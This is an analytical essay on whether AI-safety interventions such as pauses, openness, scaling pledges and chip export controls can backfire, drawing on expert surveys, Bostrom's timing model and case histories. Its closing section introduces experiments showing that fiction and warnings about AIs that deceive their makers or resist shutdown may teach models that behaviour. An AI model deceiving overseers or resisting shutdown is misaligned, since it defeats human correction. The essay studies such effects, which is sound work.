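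Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, asked 54 experts about named measures, which makes their answers easier to interpret. For each of the five measures, between 63 and 74 per cent of respondents rated its effectiveness at least 5 out of 7, so supporters of technical fixes and supporters of regulation did not form the separate camps the researchers had expected. Opinions diverged when the experts ranked the measures. Regulation was put first by 30 per cent and last by 15 per cent, and media literacy was put first by 26 per cent and last by 24 per cent. Someone who ranks a measure last may still think it does some good, so this is mainly disagreement about how much each measure helps. But the effectiveness scale gave any experts who thought a measure would make things worse no clear way to say so.

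Other surveys have the same difficulty. At the 2026 meeting on existential risk, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, while the average answer on misaligned AI slightly favoured fewer. One commenter pointed out that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, and so had to cut something even if they thought all of it was useful. Another thought the people invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking in the field. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a 2024 survey in which European experts ranked five aspects of AI governance by importance. Antitrust and open-source policies got an average rank of 3.05, and evaluations and restrictions on advanced models got 3.0. These could conflict, because the first would spread AI more widely and the second might limit who can build it, but a ranking by importance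 can't show whether anyone thought either would do harm.

The clearest split is over a more specific proposal, that governments should immediately regulate AI systems that have subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 41 per cent of AI researchers agreed with this and 40 per cent disagreed. They agreed much more on the other options, with 66 per cent opposing a ban and 78 per cent opposing never regulating such systems. Some of those who opposed immediate regulation may have thought it premature or pointless rather than harmful.

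For an earlier survey, in 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to respond to 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Fifty-one replied, and GovAI, the research centre that ran the study, reports broad consensus on many of the practices in its summary, *New Survey*. This is good evidence that experts agree on whether some actions are good or bad. But people who agree that a company should take a precaution may still disagree about whether it would help to pass a law requiring it, or to join the company and work on it. Reversal arguments in AI strategy are often about the indirect effects of steps like these.

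None of these surveys compares AI with another field, so the claim that AI is unusually prone to reversals still depends on the judgement of people like Karnofsky. A useful comparison would be to ask specialists in several fields how likely particular interventions are to do more harm than good over the same time horizon. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* had a suitable format. In late 2022, the research organisation asked 107 people knowledgeable about AI governance how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals. It illustrated the term "goal" with two examples from global health and development, better malaria vaccines and higher literacy in sub-Saharan Africa, but didn't ask respondents about funding those.

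## Case history: whether slower AI progress is safer

Between 2014 and 2026, people worried about advanced AI argued that it should arrive more slowly, that delay could make its arrival more dangerous, that speed could save billions of lives, and then again that it should slow down. Some changed their minds, while others reached a different conclusion because they counted different people's interests or meant a different kind of delay.

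### A mild preference for slowness

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom guessed that AI should probably arrive "a little bit slower" than it would by default. He also wanted slower hardware progress and a long lead for the front-runner, partly to allow more time for safety measures.

He didn't think the case for slower hardware was decisive, and he did want superintelligence eventually. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which can't hover for long and might do best to burn more fuel and reach space. But he thought people might need more insight before taking that step.

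### The overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or other inputs that could make AI progress abrupt once a restraint ends. Suppose the computing power available for training AI doubles every year, but a pause stops developers from using more than they do now for five years. When the pause ends, they can use 32 times as much at once. Without the pause, they would have gone through five doublings, with a year to learn from each generation of systems.

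Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used this argument in a February 2023 essay on the company's plans for AGI. He wrote that many people there thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff, meaning gradual progress from the first AGI to more powerful systems. One reason was that an early start would leave less of a compute overhang. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists overhangs among the ways a pause could backfire, and notes that unused algorithms can pile up as well as unused chips. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, which makes them impossible to govern.

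The overhang argument is about pausing AI while hardware keeps improving. It doesn't count against slower hardware progress, which Bostrom wanted in 2014, because that would reduce the overhang. For the same reason, it doesn't support building chips faster.

The size of the jump also depends on how the pause affects investment. AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, and they would have less reason to buy them if they couldn't use them for bigger models. If computing power grew by 40 per cent a year during the pause instead of doubling, the jump after five years would be about fivefold. A regulator could also lift the limit in stages, which would restore gradual progress as long as developers obeyed.

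Even a large jump reverses the verdict on a pause only if it adds more risk than the extra years of safety research remove.

### Bostrom's surgery model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* surprised many readers who knew Bostrom for his work on existential risk. In it, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

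The simplest version of his model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

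(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit on x would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if life afterwards were also twice as good.

The 97 per cent is so high partly because the only alternative is never to launch. Bostrom next allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, so a launch after t years has a risk of p₀e^(−rt). The expected number of remaining years is then

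E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the time they can expect afterwards, multiplied by the chance that they survive until the launch and that it goes well. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these waiting times in years:

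| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Launching now, at a 50 per cent risk that halves every year, gives an average of 700 more years, far more than the 40 from never launching. But waiting 3.9 years cuts the risk to 3.4 per cent and raises the average to about 1,230 years. So launching now can be a serious mistake even when the go/no-go model is right that it beats never launching.

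In the 50 per cent row, the longest wait comes at a moderate rate of safety progress. When progress is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough. At this level of risk, waiting is worthwhile only if safety research lowers the risk by more than about 2.3 per cent a year.

### When impatience changes sides

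People often give less weight to benefits that come later. This favours waiting in the basic model, because most of the gain from a launch is centuries away, while a disaster would take away the next few decades. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3.

The effect reverses if life after the launch is sufficiently better than life now, because waiting then delays the better years. If life would be twice as good, the same discount rate shortens the best wait from 9.2 years to 6.7. Someone who knows only that people are impatient therefore can't tell whether impatience is a reason to hurry or to wait.

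Other changes to the model move the launch date without such a reversal. Many people value a tenth extra century less than the first, which makes them more cautious about risking the years they already have. A treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if we were confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would usually launch sooner.

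His more detailed model separates the time until AGI exists from any pause between then and its full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the actual system and get its help. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to pause for a few months or years at that point, and sometimes to speed up progress beforehand to reach it sooner.

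He also models safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. With such tests, people do better under a rule for responding to the results than under a fixed date, but only if decision-makers are willing to delay when the tests go badly.

This partly reverses his 2014 position. He then wanted AI to arrive somewhat later, but under many versions of the new model it is better to reach AGI sooner. He still wants the leading developer to slow down at the end, and he finds a pause relatively attractive if the front-runner uses up its lead to take it. In 2014 he hoped for a lead of many years, but by 2026 he thought it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was a matter of months.

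### How a pause could do harm

In the model, people can choose the launch date. Bostrom acknowledges that in reality they can't, and lists over a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Development may move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Enforcement could require a powerful control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. A temporary pause might also become permanent, in which case nobody would ever get the benefits.

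Some of these harms depend on who imposes the pause. When a front-runner slows down voluntarily, the pause ends once a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. A national moratorium can last longer but may drive the work abroad or into the military. A global ban with good verification could prevent that, but if the ban turned out to be a mistake, development could not continue anywhere else.

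How good a pause has to be to be worthwhile depends on the initial risk. Suppose again that safety research halves the risk each year. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, a 3.9-year pause is better than launching at once if it ends with the risk below about 45 per cent, so even a badly run pause could be worthwhile. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the best pause lasts about seven months and adds only four years to an average life expectancy of 1,330. A side effect that raised the risk by 0.3 percentage points would cancel that gain. People who think AI is very dangerous can therefore accept most of Bostrom's list and still want a pause, while people who think the danger is small have reason to oppose even a fairly good one.

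### Whose lives count

All these results assume a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, along with more exotic questions such as whether we live in a simulation. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Leaving out future generations greatly changes the recommended delay. For someone who mainly cares about humanity's whole future, the drawback of waiting is the chance that some other disaster destroys civilisation first, and individual deaths matter much less. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, and AI risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the same kind of calculation gives a best wait of about 38 years instead of 9.4. A difference in values can add decades to the recommended delay even when people agree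 on every fact about AI.

The paper dismayed the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his views about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that the paper's stated limits let Bostrom publish striking conclusions in favour of speed and then deny that they are his recommendations. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to study first, especially if the analysis they postpone might come too late.

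He also doubts that the model captures what living people want. Many care about future generations, and he thinks most would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. Under the model, launching is the better choice even if the risk is 95 per cent and no safety progress is possible, because people would live an average of 70 more years with the launch and 40 without it. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives, but expects people's concern for their children and for their parents to roughly cancel out. This doesn't answer Häggström's point about people who aren't born yet.

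Häggström's other objection is that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This objection would apply even if the calculation were right, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. In ordinary surgery the patient decides, and a surgeon can't operate without consent just because surgery would increase the patient's expected life-years.

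The model also assumes that the worst AI can do is kill everyone. If a failed launch instead led to an outcome as bad as 1,400 years of good life is good, the go/no-go limit would fall from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent. But Bostrom also suggests that misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment.

### The return to slowing down

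In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants an international deal that includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would scale up their systems slowly, over perhaps a decade instead of one year, and would be open about everything except their models' weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, said the delay would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems.

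Scaling slowly would leave less of an overhang than stopping completely, and would let people learn from weaker systems. In Bostrom's simplest model, the best wait is about 14 years if the initial risk is 80 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best wait is about eight months. Slowing down is much easier to justify for someone who thinks the danger is very high or who gives weight to future generations.

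Two months later, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had looked for a middle way between building AI recklessly and leaving it to others, but that he had recently become convinced that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since the summer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Elon Musk responded favourably, as did Altman, who had argued for an early start in 2023. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning at the time.

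### If algorithms matter more than chips

Many proposals for slowing AI rely on limiting computing power, because chips are easier to count than ideas. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress was the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

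At first sight, this weakens the argument for slowing hardware. Suppose chips double AI's effective computing power each year and better algorithms multiply it by five, for a tenfold gain overall. Freezing the supply of chips would still leave fivefold growth, so each tenfold gain would take about 17 months instead of 12. If chips contributed the fivefold growth and algorithms the doubling, it would take more than three years.

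But developing algorithms also takes computing power, which Kaplan still calls perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. In this model, halving the computing power slows software progress by about 27 per cent, and a company would need 76 per cent more research labour to make up for it. AI systems could supply that labour, but they need chips to run on. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours restricting the computing power companies use for research. A limit on the size of single training runs would leave much of that research unrestricted.

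Better algorithms can also create an overhang, which may be hard to see in advance. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. If a pause banned large runs, researchers might think the technique hardly mattered and discover its full effect only when the pause ended. Davidson uses the example for a different question, whether AI could improve itself very quickly without more hardware, and expects scale to have little effect on the answer.

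Enforcement is the more immediate problem. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried about Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public and monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing power than the proposal assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. One reply concluded that covert projects would be easier and that the pause could not last as long. Another pointed out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models but perhaps not the strongest, so the most dangerous capabilities may still need more computing power. The replies suggest that a slowdown based on counting chips would become harder to enforce every year, though neither shows that a slowdown would be bad.

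### What could be measured

Better data could reduce some of this disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and what companies use their computing power for. These figures could show whether a slowdown was happening and whether companies were spending the extra time on safety. Tracking them would require agreed definitions. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer one for research that makes AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies relabel work that speeds up AI.

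The pace of AI progress is hard to measure. OpenAI has published a record of how well its models predict text from its own code before their later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error in these predictions had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that broader indicators of capability did not speed up nearly as much. Researchers don't agree on why. Kaplan doubts that a limit based on prediction error alone would work well.

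The initial risk and the rate at which safety research lowers it are even harder to estimate. Researchers can count how often a model fails a particular test, but nobody knows how a fall from 10 failures in 1,000 to 5 changes the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. In Bostrom's model, if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting becomes better than launching at once when the initial risk exceeds about 19 per cent. Informed people give estimates far above and far below that figure. Surveys could measure how much risk people would accept for a longer life and how much they care about future generations, but not how much weight a government should give to people who don't exist yet.

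## Case histories: openness, pledges to pause and chip export controls

In all three cases, the people responsible gave their reasons when they first acted and again when they changed course, so we can check whether they had learned something new in between.

### Openness at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit research company that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world, because it worried about concentrated power. Elon Musk, who co-chaired it with Sam Altman, argued in an interview that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible.

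Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, an outsider wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous, and sent him a blog post called "Should AI Be Open?" *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange, among messages that became public largely through the lawsuit between Musk and Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that if AI improves very abruptly once it reaches a certain level, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from the results, which didn't require sharing the science, and Musk agreed.

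The founders had thought about this before the launch. In June 2015 Altman expected a continuing discussion about which work to open-source, and in November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. So the policy was conditional in private from the start, but the founders left this condition out of their founding statement. In his email, Sutskever also gave recruitment as a more practical reason for sharing everything in the short term.

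In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term, because it would spread existing techniques at little cost. In the long term, he worried most that openness would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developer has a smaller advantage and may be unable to pause without losing the lead to a less careful one. It may also have to reject safety measures that make its AI slower or less capable.

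In Bostrom's example, making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A developer with a 12-month lead can do that work and stay ahead. It still can if openness cuts the lead to eight months, but not if openness cuts it to three. If the lead is only three months to begin with, the developer can't do the work and stay ahead even without openness, so openness does little further harm. The strength of the objection to openness therefore depends on how close the race already is.

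OpenAI's founders also hoped that many AI systems of similar ability would keep any one bad actor in check, but Bostrom pointed out that systems built on the same published code may share the same flaw. He still thought openness would make it less likely that a small group monopolised the benefits of AI, and would let outsiders look for dangers that insiders had missed. He considered openness about safety methods good on almost any view, provided it didn't reveal too much else. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness.

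Bostrom also considered Sutskever's plan to start open and close later, which could bring the early benefits of openness and avoid most of its later drawbacks. But if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI, and that guarantee was one of the main attractions of openness.

The first famous case of OpenAI holding something back came in February 2019, for a different reason from the one in the email. The company feared that people would use its language model GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading news and spam, so it published only a small version and released larger ones in stages. By the time it released the full model in November, two researchers from Brown University had already published their own replication, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The case shows that holding back a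 model gives little protection when others can soon build the same thing, but the delay did little harm, so it doesn't prove that caution was a mistake.

By 2023 OpenAI was selling access to its models, and it published almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. Sutskever told The Verge that the company's early openness had been wrong. A year later, in response to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) quoted the 2016 email as proof that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI, but ended the quotation just before the clause about recruitment.

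Others never accepted the argument. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Toner works, quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thought proprietary AI controlling what everyone reads and watches was much more dangerous than any imagined catastrophe from open-source AI.

OpenAI then partly changed direction again. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model with open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and modify it. Altman said soon afterwards that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on openness. In August it released two open-weight models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its researchers had first trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI kept its strongest models closed. Sutskever's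 argument gives little reason to withhold a model no better than what rivals can already get, so the 2025 release was compatible with his plan.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs saw this as a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and building up American open models. Their argument, like the third step of Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder, concerns what happens if the other side builds the technology and you don't. It could justify American open models even if the world would be safer with no powerful open models.

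There is still little evidence on whether open weights are good or bad overall. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers ranked the French company Mistral, which releases open weights, last on safety. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index's approach penalises open models, whose users can add safety controls suited to their own needs. The ranking can't show whether open weights are good or bad overall, because the index assesses what companies do, and most of the harm and benefit comes from what other people do with the models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends deciding how openly to release each model by assessing its risks, but finds that developers have no commonly adopted standard for doing so.

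### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic 2023). The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities advanced faster than it could put the safeguards in place. It planned to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, creating a "race to the top" in which they competed to solve safety problems.

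The obvious objection is that a careful company may stop while careless ones carry on. The 2023 policy partly addressed this objection. A footnote ruled out judging a model's danger against a baseline that included rivals' language models, because dangerous models at other companies wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The policy did allow a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. As late as May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

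The next major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unilateral commitment. Anthropic now reasoned that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It argued that if one company pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

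A company that keeps developing AI may add risk, including by pressing its rivals to go faster. It may also remove risk by staying at the frontier, through its research and its influence on rivals and lawmakers. A pause raises the total risk only if continuing would remove more risk than it adds. If continuing adds 1 percentage point of risk and removes 1.5, pausing raises the total by half a point, but if continuing removes only 0.5, pausing lowers the total by half a point. Anthropic gives reasons to think that its staying at the frontier removes some risk. It is much harder to establish that this exceeds the risk it adds, which critics who think the company is driving the race would put far higher.

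Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory study didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards for future models alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

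The new policy still includes some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all relevant competitors can show they have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. The promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case that worries most people.

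Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws, and that the rewrite was not prompted by a high risk from current systems or by any recent discovery that regulation was unlikely. If the company concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy could have required it to pause for years, and he thought this put distorting pressure on its risk assessments. If so, a stricter pledge could make a company less honest about danger, which is itself a reversal argument.

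Karnofsky also pointed out that people had raised the problem of careless rivals from the start. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of such policies, warned that the policies could increase risk if only cautious developers slowed down. It suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if it openly admitted that doing so was no longer safe. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had made a binding commitment.

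Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. The reversal does this harm even if a unilateral pause is a bad idea. Bostrom's point about openness applies here too, since rivals and governments can't rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite.

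The criticism became much louder in November 2026, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees, and having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is a poor description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The word better fits a change in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard, which it first activated that month, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

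*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners as well as a leading advocate of faster AI development known online as Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. People who want to stop AI development and people who want to speed it up can agree that Anthropic's branding is misleading, so we can't infer from the signatures how many signatories think a unilateral pause would reduce risk. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider split between the company and the safety movement that helped to create it.

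There is better evidence on whether the 2023 policy achieved what was hoped than on whether the argument for dropping the pledge is right. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better defences against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So the pledge did some good without causing a long pause. Nobody has seen what happens when a leading company stops for a year and its rivals don't. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow down together, which is consistent with the reasoning of the February rewrite.

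### American chip controls on China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It said that China was using such technology for weapons and surveillance. A few weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies, rather than aim, as before, to stay just a few generations ahead. Some people who worried about AI risk had another reason to support the controls. They thought that a leader with more time could be more careful.

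The reversal argument is that the controls make China stronger. Chinese chipmakers gain a home market without their best foreign competitor, and Chinese AI companies have to learn to get more out of each chip. Critics made the first point as early as 2022. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent.

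The phone Huawei released in 2023 with an advanced processor made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC did not prove that the export controls had backfired, though many people took it as proof. Analysts had found a chip made with similar SMIC technology in July 2022, before the controls existed, and China had been pursuing self-sufficiency in chips for years. Production also remained small. In June 2025 a senior Commerce official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By comparison, analysts had expected Nvidia to ship about a million of its H20 chips, a weaker model designed for China, in 2024.

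Controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment may also have opposite effects on Chinese chipmakers. Blocking imported chips gives them more customers, while blocking equipment makes it harder for them to supply those customers. Someone who accepts the protected-market argument could therefore want to sell China more chips but still withhold the equipment.

DeepSeek became the main example in the argument about efficiency. It reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s for under $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 export rules, and the United States did not restrict it until October 2023. V3 therefore shows what a skilled team could do with good imported chips, but it is weak evidence of how the team would manage without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that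 the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

Even if scarcity did make Chinese developers more efficient, the gain would have to be large to reverse the effect of the controls. Suppose the controls cut China's computing power to a quarter of what it would have been, and the pressure makes each chip twice as useful. China then has half the effective computing power it would have had. The controls would have strengthened China only if they had more than quadrupled efficiency. When DeepSeek publishes its methods, American companies with more chips can use them too, so the gap between the countries may stay the same while AI advances faster everywhere. China still benefits, but much less than the reversal argument requires. Someone who cares more about the overall pace of AI than about which country leads could consider the faster pace a serious drawback.

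In April 2025 the American government began to require licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped most sales, but in July it said it would allow them again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the change by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. The administration had thus accepted part of the reversal argument, although many members of Congress had not.

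China's response complicates that argument. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when the United States was willing to sell them. Offering the chips evidently didn't remove China's motive to replace them, though the motive might have been weaker if the controls had never existed. By November 2026 the House chairs were worried about American companies' dependence on Chinese models, so the controls hadn't kept China from building competitive AI. To know whether the controls helped China do so, we would need to know how good Chinese models would have been with unrestricted access to chips.

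### The cases compared

These cases are famous because somebody changed course, so we can't use them to estimate how often the value of AI interventions reverses. The table lists OpenAI's two changes separately because they happened for different reasons.

| Reversal | Was the consideration known at the start? | New fact or new weight? | Has evidence settled it? | Did the reversal suit the actor? |
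|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI becomes less open, 2016–2023 | Yes. Altman proposed limits on releasing dangerous technology before the launch. | Mostly new weight, as the founders had expected. | No. The fears about GPT-2 were not borne out, but the argument about advanced AI is untested. | Yes. It protected a business selling access to models. |
| OpenAI releases open weights again, 2025 | Partly. The benefits of openness were familiar, but strong Chinese open models were not. | Mostly a new fact. | No. | Probably. Rivals were attracting developers with free models. |
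| Anthropic drops its unilateral pledge, 2026 | Yes. METR described the problem in 2023. | Mostly new weight. The ambiguity of the tests was a new fact. | No. The situation it fears had not arisen. | Yes. It removed a possible obstacle to growth. |
| The United States eases chip controls, 2025–2026 | Yes. Critics predicted in 2022 that China would build up its own industry. | Both. DeepSeek's success was new, but people disagree about what it shows. | No. Nobody can observe China without the controls. | Yes. Nvidia gained sales and the government a share of the revenue. |

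In most of these cases, people acted on a danger they had known about for years but had previously given less weight. This supports West's view that known reversals often come from misjudging a familiar risk, but only weakly, because the table can't include considerations that nobody has thought of.

When a reversal suited the actor who made it, the argument for it deserves closer examination. But the original positions were convenient too. Openness helped OpenAI recruit researchers who could have earned more elsewhere, and a pledge to pause helped Anthropic present itself as the responsible company.

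## Experiments on AI models in which an intervention had the opposite effect

Researchers can test an intervention on AI models by training several versions of a model that differ in one respect, asking them all the same questions and counting the bad answers. Nobody can do this with Anthropic's pledge or the American chip controls, because history can't be rerun with one decision changed. In 2025 and 2026, some experiments on models found effects opposite to the ones most people would have predicted.

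Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Some developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage that uses better text. In post-training, developers teach the model to act as a helpful assistant and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.

### Text about misaligned AI

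A lot of writing about AI describes machines that deceive their makers or resist being switched off. Some of it is meant as a warning, which we would expect to make such behaviour less likely. The reversal argument is that these warnings make it more likely, because they end up in pretraining data and models learn from them that this is how an AI behaves.

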